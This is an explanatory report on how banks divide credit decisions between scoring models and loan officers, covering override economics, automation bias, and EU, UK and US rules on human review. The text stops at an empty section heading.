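# Keeping human judgement in AI-assisted bank credit decisions: what practitioner studies show

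## How banks divide a credit decision between a score and a person

In credit assessment, a lender judges whether an applicant will repay a loan. For most of banking history, staff did this by reading papers and meeting the customer. Banks now usually begin with a credit score, a number computed from an applicant's data and used to rank applicants by how likely they are to repay. Many still leave part of the decision to a loan officer, an employee who assesses loan applications.

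A credit process is a hybrid arrangement if both a computer system and a person can affect the decision. Some banks let the loan officer set the score aside, while others let the officer do little more than ask for a second look. Banks can partly measure whether the officer improves lending, because they know which borrowers repay and which default (fail to repay the loan as agreed). But they do not normally learn what refused applicants would have done, which complicates almost every attempt to measure human judgement in lending.

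### One application, from form to notice

In an invented example, a self-employed electrician asks her bank for a loan to replace a van. She or an adviser fills in a form with her income, rent, other debts, the sum she wants and what it is for. A person or a program then checks the stated income against her tax returns. This work is dull but it matters, because a wrong digit in the income field goes into every later calculation.

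The bank then queries a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders. The reply lists her open loans and any missed payments. The bank can add data it already holds, such as the transactions on her current account. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One of the banks had an older system that used application and bureau data, and had added a model trained on customers' transactions. Staff there reported fewer defaults when the bank used both.

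Two kinds of software may now process the electrician's data. A rule-based system applies rules written by people, such as refusing anyone under 18 or anyone whose repayments would exceed a fixed share of income. A learning model uses records of past loans, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate the loans that customers repaid from those that went bad. In logistic regression, the traditional method, the software multiplies each fact about the applicant by its weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and converts *z* into a default risk of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Models built from decision trees instead sort applicants through successive yes-or-no questions, and often combine many trees.

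Decision trees are now the main type of model for credit scoring at the 13 European banks described in *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), which draws on workshops with banking supervisors. Although these are machine-learning models, none of the banks lets a model keep learning once it is in use, so the electrician would be scored by the same model on Friday as on Monday.

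Banks commonly use rules and learned models side by side, and legal limits take precedence. For example, Dutch lending standards cap how much a consumer may borrow based on the household's finances. Kuiper and colleagues report that banks must respect this cap regardless of an AI system's output.

The bank uses all this to produce its own rating of the electrician, an estimated default risk of 15%. It compares this with its cut-off, the estimated risk above which, under its rules, it refuses credit. Suppose the cut-off is 13.8%. Her estimated risk is slightly above that, and the bank has a referral band, a middle range of scores in which the system passes the case to a person.

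The loan officer who opens the file sees that the applicant's income fell sharply for five months last year. This is hard information, meaning facts that can be recorded as numbers or categories. The officer rings the applicant, who explains that she broke a wrist and has since signed two maintenance contracts. The reason for the gap and the officer's impression that her explanation makes sense are soft information, which is difficult to record on a form. Some soft information can become hard. If the bank adds a box for "income gap due to illness", the reason becomes a category that a model can use, but the officer's impression is still not recorded.

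The officer approves the loan and enters a reason. This is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The bank then sends the customer a notice with the terms. If the answer had been no, it would have sent a refusal, and the law in the United States and the EU prescribes parts of what a refusal must say. A refusal under a written rule is easy to explain. If the refusal is based on a model with several hundred decision trees, the bank needs a further calculation to find which facts moved the estimate most. If the officer refused on soft grounds, no calculation can supply the reason.

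### Why the middle cases go to a person

The cut-off in this example comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose the loan earns the bank 800 if the customer repays and loses 5,000 if she defaults. With a default risk of *p*, the expected profit is

(1 − *p*) × 800 − *p* × 5,000 = 800 − 5,800*p*.

The expected profit is zero when *p* = 800/5,800, or 13.8%. The average loan makes money below that break-even risk and loses money above it. One default loses more than six good loans earn, so a lender may sensibly refuse people who will most probably repay. The bank sets its referral band around the break-even point, from 10% to 18%.

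| Estimated default risk | Expected profit per loan | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 510 | system approves |
| 10% | 220 | referral band begins |
| 13.8% | 0 | break-even |
| 15% (the electrician) | −70 | loan officer decides |
| 18% | −244 | referral band ends |
| 30% | −940 | system refuses |

Near the break-even point, the bank gains or loses little by following the score, so even modest extra knowledge can change which decision is right. If the bank lends to 100 applicants like the electrician, each with an estimated risk of 15%, 15 default and it loses 7,000. If it follows its cut-off and refuses them all, it makes nothing. But if a loan officer can sort them into 50 whose true risk is 8% and 50 whose true risk is 22%, the bank can lend only to the safer half. Four of them default, and it earns 46 × 800 − 4 × 5,000 = 16,800. That is 168 for each of the 100 cases reviewed, so the review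 is worthwhile if it costs less than that in staff time.

The same officer would not improve decisions about applicants with an estimated risk of 3%. Even if the officer sorted them into a group at 1% and a group at 5%, the bank should lend to both. An officer with no real insight does harm inside the band, because choosing 50 of the 100 at random produces an expected loss of 3,500, before wages.

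The bank has to judge how wide to make the band. Part of the width allows for uncertainty about the amounts used to calculate the break-even risk. If the bank recovered more from defaulters and lost only 4,000, the break-even risk would rise to 16.7%; it would fall to 11.8% if the bank lost 6,000. Both figures lie inside the band. The model's estimate is also uncertain, particularly for applicants unlike those in the bank's past loans. A wider band lets staff catch more of the resulting mistakes, but it also means more applicants wait for a review.

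### Four ways to divide the work

The referral band is one of several arrangements. At one end of the range, the system advises and a person decides every case. One of the Dutch banks used a mortgage tool of this type in 2021. A logistic regression with around ten variables gave each application a traffic-light colour to support middle-office employees, who process applications behind the branch. The bank did not show those employees in detail how the tool worked, to prevent them from gaming it. But an employee who does not know why an application is amber cannot tell whether the model has already counted a gap in income, and may mark the applicant down for it a second time.

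With a referral band, the system decides the clear cases and people decide the rest. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, defines a similar category, "semi-autonomous" systems, as those that can make a range of decisions on their own but involve human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. The lender decides which cases count as ambiguous, and it can greatly reduce human discretion by narrowing the band, without cutting any jobs or changing how it describes the process.

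In a third arrangement, the system decides and a person only explains the decision. Outsiders may mistake this for one of the arrangements above, since the customer still deals with a human being. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the European Central Bank's summary of what 13 banks told it, describes the "human in the loop" as central to banks' processes, but at some of them this person only explains the credit decision to customers who ask. Kuiper and colleagues likewise identify the human in the loop at Dutch banks as the adviser, who informs the customer and acts as a potential ethical safeguard. An adviser can inform customers without any power over the outcome, but needs at least the power to send a case back to act as a safeguard.

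Finally, the system may decide alone, with staff only building and checking the model. Online lenders come closest to this. In *fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives*, Cometa contrasts traditional banks, where expert judgement plays a significant part and decisions take days or weeks, with financial-technology lenders, which decide in minutes and often have people review only escalated cases.

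The best arrangement for a loan depends largely on its size and on how much of the relevant knowledge is soft. Consumer loans are small, numerous and similar, so a model has plenty of past cases to learn from and reviewing each loan adds little. If the loan in the example were a tenth of the size, earning 80 or losing 500, the same skilled officer would add about 17 per case, which would pay for very little staff time. Full automation, or automation with a narrow referral band, makes sense for these loans.

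Mortgages are large, but they rely mostly on hard information such as payslips, a valuation and a bureau record. A system can handle the standard cases and leave irregular incomes and unusual properties to people. The case for leaving the decision with a person is strongest for small-business loans. The sums are larger, the firms differ from one another, and the owner's reputation or the loss of a key customer may not show in last year's accounts. If the loan in the example were twenty times the size, the officer's contribution would be worth 3,360 per case, enough to pay for a visit to the premises. The smallest business loans are an exception because they resemble consumer loans to the owner.

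Banks' own accounts fit this pattern. According to the ECB, AI supports human decisions in credit scoring except for small retail loans, and banks are beginning to apply closer human oversight to larger applications and more complex products.

### Override records

An override can go in either direction. An officer may approve an applicant whom the system recommended refusing, as with the electrician. Lenders often call this a low-side override, because the applicant's score is too low. Refusing an applicant who passed is a high-side override. A useful record includes the score and recommendation at the time, the version of the model, the final decision, the officer's reason, and the names of the officer and of whoever approved the exception. To count the reasons later, many banks have staff choose from a list of codes, but soft information, the usual ground for an override, fits badly into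 a code.

Supervisors expect banks to study these records as well as keep them. If a bank uses its own ratings to calculate how much capital it must hold, Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires it to document when staff may override a rating and who approves the override. The bank must also analyse how the affected loans perform afterwards, including the results for each person responsible. These rules cover overrides of the rating, not of the decision to lend, but overriding the rating often leads to overriding the decision. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, issued guidance on credit scoring in 1997 that covered overrides in both directions. It treated them partly as a fair lending issue, since staff may grant exceptions to some groups of customers more readily than to others.

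Approvals are straightforward to analyse. Suppose officers approved 200 applicants, each with an estimated 15% risk of default. The model's estimate implies 30 defaults and a loss of 14,000. If only 22 default, the bank makes 32,400, and the officers seem to have known something that the model did not capture. This evidence is not conclusive, because even if the model were exactly right, chance alone would produce 22 or fewer defaults about one time in fifteen.

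A bank can't test refusals the same way, because rejected applicants never had the chance to repay it. The record shows only that the officer was worried. To find out whether the worry was justified, the bank would have to lend to some of these applicants anyway, or track their later borrowing elsewhere through a credit bureau. A bank that examines only its approvals will therefore notice when an officer is too generous but not when one is too cautious.

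The override rate is also hard to interpret on its own. If officers override the system in 1% of referred cases, the model may be very good, or the officers may have stopped reading the files. A bank can distinguish between these explanations by mixing test files with known errors into officers' work, or by asking some officers for a judgement before they see the score.

### How far lenders have automated

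The many official figures on AI in finance provide little information about the share of loan applications that software decides alone. The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the responding firms use AI.

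Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% have deployed AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Most agents support human decisions. Among these firms, 46% have systems that can execute actions within predefined rules, 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% use agents for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes, or plan to in the coming year.

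The share of British lenders that automate credit decisions could be higher than 9%, because the respondents include insurers and investment firms, and an ordinary scoring model that approves a loan without human help is not an agent in the usual sense. In its 2024 survey, which also covered the whole of finance, the Bank of England asked a broader question and found that 55% of all AI uses involved some automated decision-making, although only 2% were fully autonomous.

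The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) puts the share of EU banks that use AI at 92%. The EBA's *Nearly all EU banks use AI* (2026) puts it at 99%, up 26 percentage points since 2023. The 2025 document lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses but does not give the share of banks that use AI for it.

Nearly every EU bank uses AI for something, but perhaps only one large bank in seven used it to score credit. This is a rough estimate based on the ECB's workshops, where ten of the 13 participants used AI for credit scoring. The ECB describes those ten as about 67% of the large banks that reported having such systems in operation, which implies about 15 banks out of the 110 whose 2024 reports Singh and colleagues draw on.

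The gap may partly reflect how AI is defined. Singh and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A bank could refuse thousands of applicants a week using logistic regression and a fixed cut-off, without human review, and still report no AI in its credit scoring. The ECB's summary is vague about automation, describing small retail loans as "sometimes" automated on one page and "often" on another. Singh and colleagues add that the sample is small and should not be used to generalise about the whole sector.

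### Language models and the credit file

In lending, banks use language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly for paperwork. No bank at the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring; the banks cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness, and preferred established methods. Language models can help prepare the file that a loan officer reads by pulling figures out of scanned accounts, summarising long documents and drafting the credit memo, which sets out the case for or against a business loan.

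McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* reports on a survey of 44 institutions in the second half of 2024. Of these, 27% were piloting generative AI to synthesise information for credit decisions, and none had fully deployed it for this. Simpler tools were further along, with 24% of institutions having fully deployed applications for ad hoc tasks. Several banks included assistants for document processing and quick questions in this category. The survey is two years old and the models have improved a great deal since, so these shares are probably out of date.

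More recent testimony suggests that the division of labour has held, at least in related work. For *Banks are using AI to review loans*, Lugo (2026) spoke to accounting advisers about how American banks estimate losses on existing loans. The advisers described AI that updates borrowers' credit scores and property values, checks whether properties are up for sale and matches terms across loan documents, while people still decide the final estimate.

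Preparing a file also influences the decision, however, because condensing forty pages into two means choosing which facts the officer will weigh. A remark about the owner's health or a dispute with a supplier may be the first thing left out. Language models also sometimes produce false statements in fluent prose. More than two in five institutions in McKinsey's survey had slowed development after disappointing results, citing insufficient accuracy among the reasons. An officer can catch false statements in a summary only by checking the original documents, which takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

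## Why banks keep a person in the decision, and the case against it

An officer who phones applicants and checks original documents costs money, and a bank could save most of it by letting a model's score decide every case. Banks that keep the officer hope a person will notice things the model misses, and they want someone to hear the applicant's side and answer for the decision. Critics reply that officers disagree with one another, respond to their bonuses, have prejudices and misjudge how far to trust a computer. EU law partly limits the bank's choice by giving many applicants a right to human review.

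### Knowledge that stays with the officer

The main economic theory of soft information in firms comes from Jeremy Stein's *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2002). In Stein's model, who should decide where a firm's money goes depends on whether the people who gather information can prove it to their superiors. Soft information can be verified only by the person who collected it. A branch officer who has known an electrician for ten years may be sure that she pays her debts, but head office has only the officer's word for it, and an officer trying to push through a bad loan would say the same.

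Loan officers will make the effort to get to know borrowers only if what they learn can affect the decision. If head office decides only on what it can verify, officers stop collecting information it can't verify. But staff can pass hard information, such as a tax return, to head office intact. In Stein's model, a hierarchy may then produce more research than a decentralised firm, because managers compete for funds by documenting their case. The theory therefore favours local decisions about small firms with thin records and central decisions about borrowers with good records. It also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because if a bank removes officers' discretion and later finds that they know little beyond the score, its own policy may be the cause.

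José Liberti and Mitchell Petersen, in *Information: Hard and Soft* (2019), treat hard and soft information as two ends of a scale. Hard information keeps its meaning whoever collects it, so a bank can have one person gather it and another person, or a program, decide. Soft information depends on its context, and some of it is lost when staff turn it into a number. If a bank asks officers to rate an applicant's character from one to five, one officer may give a four where another would give a two.

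The usual reply is that banks can now record much of what officers once learned in conversation. Current-account transactions, for example, show month by month whether a customer is short of money. Unverifiable knowledge is also hard to distinguish from favouritism, since head office cannot tell whether an officer approved the electrician's loan because of knowledge of her business or friendship with her brother. Stein's argument supports discretion only if the bank can check the officer's judgement in another way, such as by tracking how the loans the officer approved perform.

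### Cases that do not fit the form

Bankers who defend human judgement often tell stories about unusual applicants. For *Crediting Humans*, a study of German consumer lending up to about one million euros, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The payment easily covered the ten months until his pension started, but the bank's system registered no current income and so would always have recommended refusal. Another banker recalled a home loan to parents on parental leave, which the bank could make only because an employee processed the application by hand.

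Anyone at head office could verify the sum in a severance letter or the date in a pension statement, so these stories are not really about soft information. The problem is that the form has no field for such details. One banker complained that online applications lack even a box for free text.

Defenders of automation can argue that the bank should add a field for severance pay, which would work for that circumstance, but there are hundreds of others, and a learning model cannot estimate a reliable weight for one that appears in only a dozen past loans. A person can compare the payment with ten months of bills without having seen a similar case. The adviser added that an AI could not currently assess the couple's situation. That was a fair description of the bank's rule-based software, but current language models can follow this reasoning if given the letter.

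A referral band does not necessarily catch these applicants. In the process that Züger and colleagues describe, the system shows a green, yellow or red light, and a yellow light sends the case to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system. But an applicant with no recorded income is likely to get a red light. The yellow band covers only people whose estimated risk is close to the cut-off, so it can miss someone whose estimate is badly wrong because a decisive fact is missing. Someone at the front desk has to notice the problem and have the power to take the case out of the system. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling", and propose adding it to the nine roles that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues had identified for people in automated processes. Advisers who may only explain decisions cannot do this, even if their bank's yellow band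 is wide.

Conditions can also change for everyone at once. A model fitted to loans from years of cheap energy may underestimate the risk of lending to bakeries after energy prices double. Defaults take months or years to appear in the data, while an officer can react to the news the same week. Yet this is a weak argument for discretion over individual loans. If the shock affects all bakeries, the bank can tighten its rule centrally, which is better than leaving hundreds of officers to guess. The officers' experience also comes from the years of cheap energy.

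A person can also correct plain mistakes. According to the experts Züger and colleagues interviewed, applicants' input errors often stand in the way of a loan, and front-desk advisers help prevent these errors. Software can catch some of them by comparing the form with payslips or account data. A reviewer who sees only the score and the typed fields will catch very few, because a wrong income looks as plausible as a right one.

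### When an override pays

Whether a loan officer's extra knowledge justifies an override depends on how strong that knowledge is and how far the score is from the cut-off. The electrician's loan earns the bank 800 if she repays and loses it 5,000 if she defaults, so the bank breaks even at a default risk of 13.8%. At her scored risk of 15%, the expected result is a loss of 70.

Suppose the officer learns that she has signed maintenance contracts that cover her instalments. Suppose also that, among applicants with the same score, 60% of those who go on to repay have such contracts, but only 30% of those who default. Out of 1,000 applicants with a 15% risk, 850 will repay and 150 will default. The contracts are held by 510 of the repayers and 45 of the defaulters, so the risk among applicants with contracts is 45/555, or 8.1%. The expected result of lending to one of them is

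800 − 5,800 × 0.081 ≈ 330.

The same calculation is quicker in odds, the number of defaulters divided by the number of repayers. The officer multiplies the old odds by the evidence ratio, which is how common the evidence is among defaulters divided by how common it is among repayers:

new odds = (15/85) × (30/60) = 0.088,

which is again a risk of 8.1%. Lending pays if the new odds are below 800/5,000, or 0.16. It follows how strong the evidence must be to reverse the recommendation at each score.

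| Scored default risk | Decision at the cut-off | Evidence ratio that justifies an override |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | approve | above 3.0 |
| 10% | approve | above 1.4 |
| 15% | refuse | below 0.91 |
| 18% | refuse | below 0.73 |
| 30% | refuse | below 0.37 |
| 50% | refuse | below 0.16 |

At a scored risk of 15%, even a mildly reassuring fact is enough to justify the loan. At 30%, the maintenance contracts would not be enough, because they would lower the risk only to 17.6% and the bank would still expect to lose about 220. Even if the couple living on severance pay had a scored risk of 50%, proof that they can cover every bill until the pension starts could plausibly be enough.

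The table gives less support for acting on hunches. A financial researcher told Züger and colleagues about a lender that turns down even consumer loans if the employee has a bad gut feeling about an application that otherwise looks good. For an applicant with a 5% risk of default, that policy is profitable only if the feeling arises more than three times as often with future defaulters as with future repayers. As with other refusals, the lender can't easily check whether it does.

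The evidence must also be new to the model. The ratio compares people with the same score, and among them a missed payment already reflected in that score may be as common in defaulters as in repayers. The ratio is then 1, and the risk does not change.

If the officer's impression does not help predict repayment, the risk remains 15% and the override still loses 70 on average. The officer may never notice, because about 85 of every 100 applicants approved this way will repay. Each of them will look like a success for human judgement, although the group as a whole loses money.

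A bank can tolerate many unfounded overrides near the cut-off. If an override based on evidence as good as the maintenance contracts earns 330, and one based on no evidence loses 70, the bank breaks even when about 17.5% of overrides are well founded, ignoring staff costs. For applicants with a scored risk of 30%, each unfounded override loses 940 instead of 70.

### Disagreement, bonuses and prejudice

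Two competent officers can read the same file differently. If one puts the electrician's risk at 12% and the other at 18%, whether she gets the loan depends on who reads her file. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurer whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by around 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. Lending differs from insurance pricing, but both require trained staff to judge risk from mixed evidence.

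A bank can reduce the differences between officers' decisions by having two people review a case, as the German lenders do when a yellow light brings in the risk analyst. But consistency also means that a model that misreads severance pay misreads it for every couple, and if many banks rely on the same credit bureau, an error in its data can follow an applicant from one bank to the next. When officers judge cases differently, an applicant rejected by one bank might still be approved by another.

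An agency problem is a conflict between what benefits the employee and what benefits the lender. It can do more damage than random disagreement because it pushes decisions in one direction. Züger and colleagues point out that staff will tend to be cautious if promotion or bonuses depend on accurate forecasts, and to take risks if these rewards depend on loan volume. For example, an officer who earns a bonus for each approved loan and loses nothing when one fails has a reason to approve every applicant.

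In theory, the bank could give the officer 2.5% of each loan's profit or loss, so the officer would gain 20 when a loan performs and lose 125 when it defaults. The officer would then break even at a default probability of 20/145, or 13.8%, the same as the bank. But a default may come after the officer has spent the bonus or left the bank, and few employees would accept a contract under which one bad loan cancels the reward for six good ones.

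Taking away discretion does not remove the conflict either. An adviser with a sales target who cannot override the score can still influence it by leaving a debt off the form or describing irregular income as regular. One of the Dutch banks hid the details of its mortgage tool from staff for fear they would game it this way.

Credit officers can mistake prejudice for experience. An adviser told Züger and colleagues that some staff in the credit department refuse customers from a particular sector because "we've had a default there before". One default is very little evidence. If the bank had made ten loans in that sector and one had failed, the default rate would be 10%, below the break-even risk in the example. Refusing customers because of a generalisation about their ethnicity or sex is also illegal in most countries. Using a model avoids the officer's personal reaction, though the model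 can learn discrimination from past decisions or from data, such as postcodes, that stand in for a protected characteristic. The bank can test a model on thousands of applicants at once, whereas a single officer may not handle enough comparable cases for a pattern to show.

### Too much trust in the score, and too little

Even an honest and unprejudiced officer has to decide how much weight to give the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish two errors. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system gave no warning, as when an officer sees a green light and so doesn't notice a mistyped income. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when an officer refuses the couple although the severance letter is in the file. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*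 (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task. When the automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid missed it more often than students who worked without one.

Carelessness only partly explains why officers accept recommendations without checking them. If a system is usually right, most checks find nothing, and a busy officer learns to skip them. Officers also risk taking all the blame if they override a good recommendation, whereas the system shares the blame if they follow a bad one. Even among the applicants with maintenance contracts, about one in twelve will default, and the officer's name will be on the file. Züger and colleagues found that staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. Some staff also overestimate the technology. Employees who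 used the German systems daily called them AI, while managers explained that they ran on fixed rules.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: rejecting a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. In lending, an officer may remember the one customer with a good score who defaulted and forget the twenty who repaid. The same researchers later found that people use an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A bank might therefore lose less by allowing small adjustments than by requiring staff to follow the system exactly and having them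 work around it.

These two tendencies make training difficult, because telling officers about the model's mistakes may reduce one officer's blind trust but deepen another's distrust. Züger and colleagues found both attitudes among their interviewees. Most considered human expertise superior, while others preferred the system's recommendations, which they saw as more objective. Officers need to know which mistakes the model makes, such as not counting severance pay as income, because a general warning that it can be wrong doesn't help with a particular file.

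### The price of waiting

Human review also delays credit decisions. In *AI and Human Oversight*, a general framework for matching human involvement to risk, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) accept that review can hold up urgent decisions and recommend keeping it in proportion to the stakes. A bank may lose more from good applicants going elsewhere while they wait than it pays in reviewers' wages.

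The 555 applicants with maintenance contracts earn the bank 183,000 in total. If a fifth of the repayers took a faster offer from a competitor while all 45 defaulters, who have fewer alternatives, stayed, the bank would keep 408 repayers and its profit would fall to 101,400. This assumption is pessimistic, but the risk of losing repayers to faster lenders explains why banks with online competitors reserve human review for larger loans and doubtful cases. Applicants whom the score would refuse anyway have less to lose from waiting.

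### Someone to answer for the decision

Two further arguments for keeping a person would hold even if officers predicted default no better than the score. The first is accountability. A program cannot be questioned by a regulator or dismissed, so many people want an identifiable person to be responsible. Giving that person enough control to deserve the responsibility is harder than naming them. An officer who signs sixty files a day could take the blame for any of them without having had time to judge it. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed in this way for a failure that began elsewhere, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Responsibility for a faulty model belongs with the managers who chose it and set its cut-off, whether or not an officer signed the file.

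The second argument for keeping a person in the decision is that applicants want a hearing. A refusal can decide whether someone moves house or keeps a business going, and applicants may accept it more readily after explaining their circumstances to someone who listened. Züger and colleagues cite research in which people initially trusted decisions involving a human more than fully automated ones. But a hearing with someone who cannot change the result may only add to the frustration, and an applicant who expects prejudice may prefer a machine. EU law does more than British or American law to support applicants who want a hearing.

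### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the applicant. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

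In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-634/21 that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation of the score, since the lender could not give one and SCHUFA would not have had to.

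Züger and colleagues take the ruling to mean that a process remains automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so applying the ruling to a bank's own model extends it. That extension is reasonable, because approval without judgement protects the applicant no better when the score comes from the bank itself than when it comes from another company.

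In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the company responsible for such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. Providing a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A bank might tell the electrician, for example, that her estimated risk would have been 11% without the five-month fall in income. This right covers only automated decisions, so it does not help an applicant whom an officer refused on a personal impression.

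The new consumer credit directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers more of the decisions that combine automation with human judgement. According to the European Parliament's summary, consumers should have a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing. This includes partly automated assessments, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by adding an officer. Under Article 18, consumers can ask for a clear explanation, give their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), so the right is about two weeks old. It does not cover the electrician's van, because she is borrowing for her business and not as a consumer.

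The EU's AI Act adds duties covering the system as a whole. It classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every loan.

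These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review gives the earlier date as 2 August 2026 and lists credit assessment among the uses affected. A private bank's system already in use on the new date is exempt until the bank significantly changes its design. The regulation also weakened a general duty on staff knowledge by requiring companies to support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. This change is awkward for banking, where some staff cannot tell fixed rules from a learning model.

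| EU rule | Human role | Applies from | The electrician's loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | intervention on request after a solely automated decision | 25 May 2018 | covered if no person really decides |
| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | explanation and review on request if the assessment involved automated processing | 20 November 2026 | not covered, because she is borrowing for business |
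| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | trained overseers with authority to reverse the output | 2 December 2027, with an exemption for existing systems | probably covered, if the system counts as AI |

In Germany, managers described their systems to Züger and colleagues as software that only executes rules written by people. The AI Act is not meant to cover such software, but Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing whether it uses AI or only rules written by people.

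Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the contract exception in a May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, a company could decide automatically even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank could then more easily argue that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract, but the change would not by itself end the applicant's right to ask for a person to be involved afterwards. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the governments had agreed their position but the Parliament had not. The existing Article 22 remains the law for now.

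### British and American rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with looser rules. Lenders may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell applicants about the decision, let them give their views and challenge it, and provide human intervention on request. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not exempt a lender from these rules. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts.

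US federal law gives a refused applicant no general right to human review. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, instead entitle the applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, and a lender can't satisfy this duty by saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The duty is the same whether a model or an officer decided, so an officer who refuses on a bad feeling has to turn it into a stated reason. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an applicant can also dispute errors in a credit bureau's file, such as an incorrectly recorded debt, but this right doesn't oblige the lender to listen to an explanation of a debt that was recorded correctly.

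### Whether these duties produce a reviewer who only signs

A common objection to such laws is that they create jobs that serve no purpose. Züger and colleagues write that Article 22 has already led organisations to include people in automated processes only as a formality. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that people cannot provide the oversight that human-oversight policies require. He added that these policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate, and he would rely on institutions to oversee the algorithms instead. Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms, but a bank is also tempted to point to its reviewer when someone questions its model.

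The override calculation suggests that signing off on the system's recommendation is often sensible. A reviewer who reads the same fields as the model usually has no new evidence, so the ratio is 1 and the recommendation remains the best decision. To improve on it, even more conscientious reviewers would need different information, such as the original documents or a conversation with the applicant, and the time to use it.

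The SCHUFA ruling gives banks less reason to use a sham human review, because Article 22 still applies if the person who signs the decision relies strongly on a score. Such reliance is hard to prove, however, because a low override rate is not conclusive evidence of it. An investigator would have to look at how long each review took, which documents the officer opened and what happened when the officer disagreed.

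The objection has less force against the consumer credit directive, because the review starts with an applicant who has something to add. The couple can produce the severance letter, which gives the reviewer evidence the model lacked. Reviewers will also see far fewer files than if they had to approve every application. But the right to a review helps only people who know about it and can guess what to bring. Banking experts told Züger and colleagues that consumers know too little about the criteria lenders use, so a poor explanation of the refusal can undermine the review. The reviewer also needs authority to change the result, and the directive does not guarantee the applicant a different answer.

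Green's preference for institutional oversight suits another kind of error, the kind that repeats across many cases. If a model refuses every couple living on severance pay, a reviewer may see one such case a year and treat it as an isolated oddity, while a team that studies complaints and overrides across the bank can find the pattern and correct the form. A couple already waiting for an answer would still need an employee with the power to reopen their file.

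## Interviews in banks where staff can overrule the score

At the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied, some employees have the power to reopen such a file. Sabbar and Habib Zadeh Khiyaban (2021) describe similar powers in Tehran, where they interviewed 38 bank practitioners for *AI-Driven credit risk assessment in Iranian banking*. Most interviewees in both countries think that people should keep these powers, and they explain how and why staff use them. But neither team checked whether customers repaid the loans that staff had approved against the system's advice.

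### The German interviews

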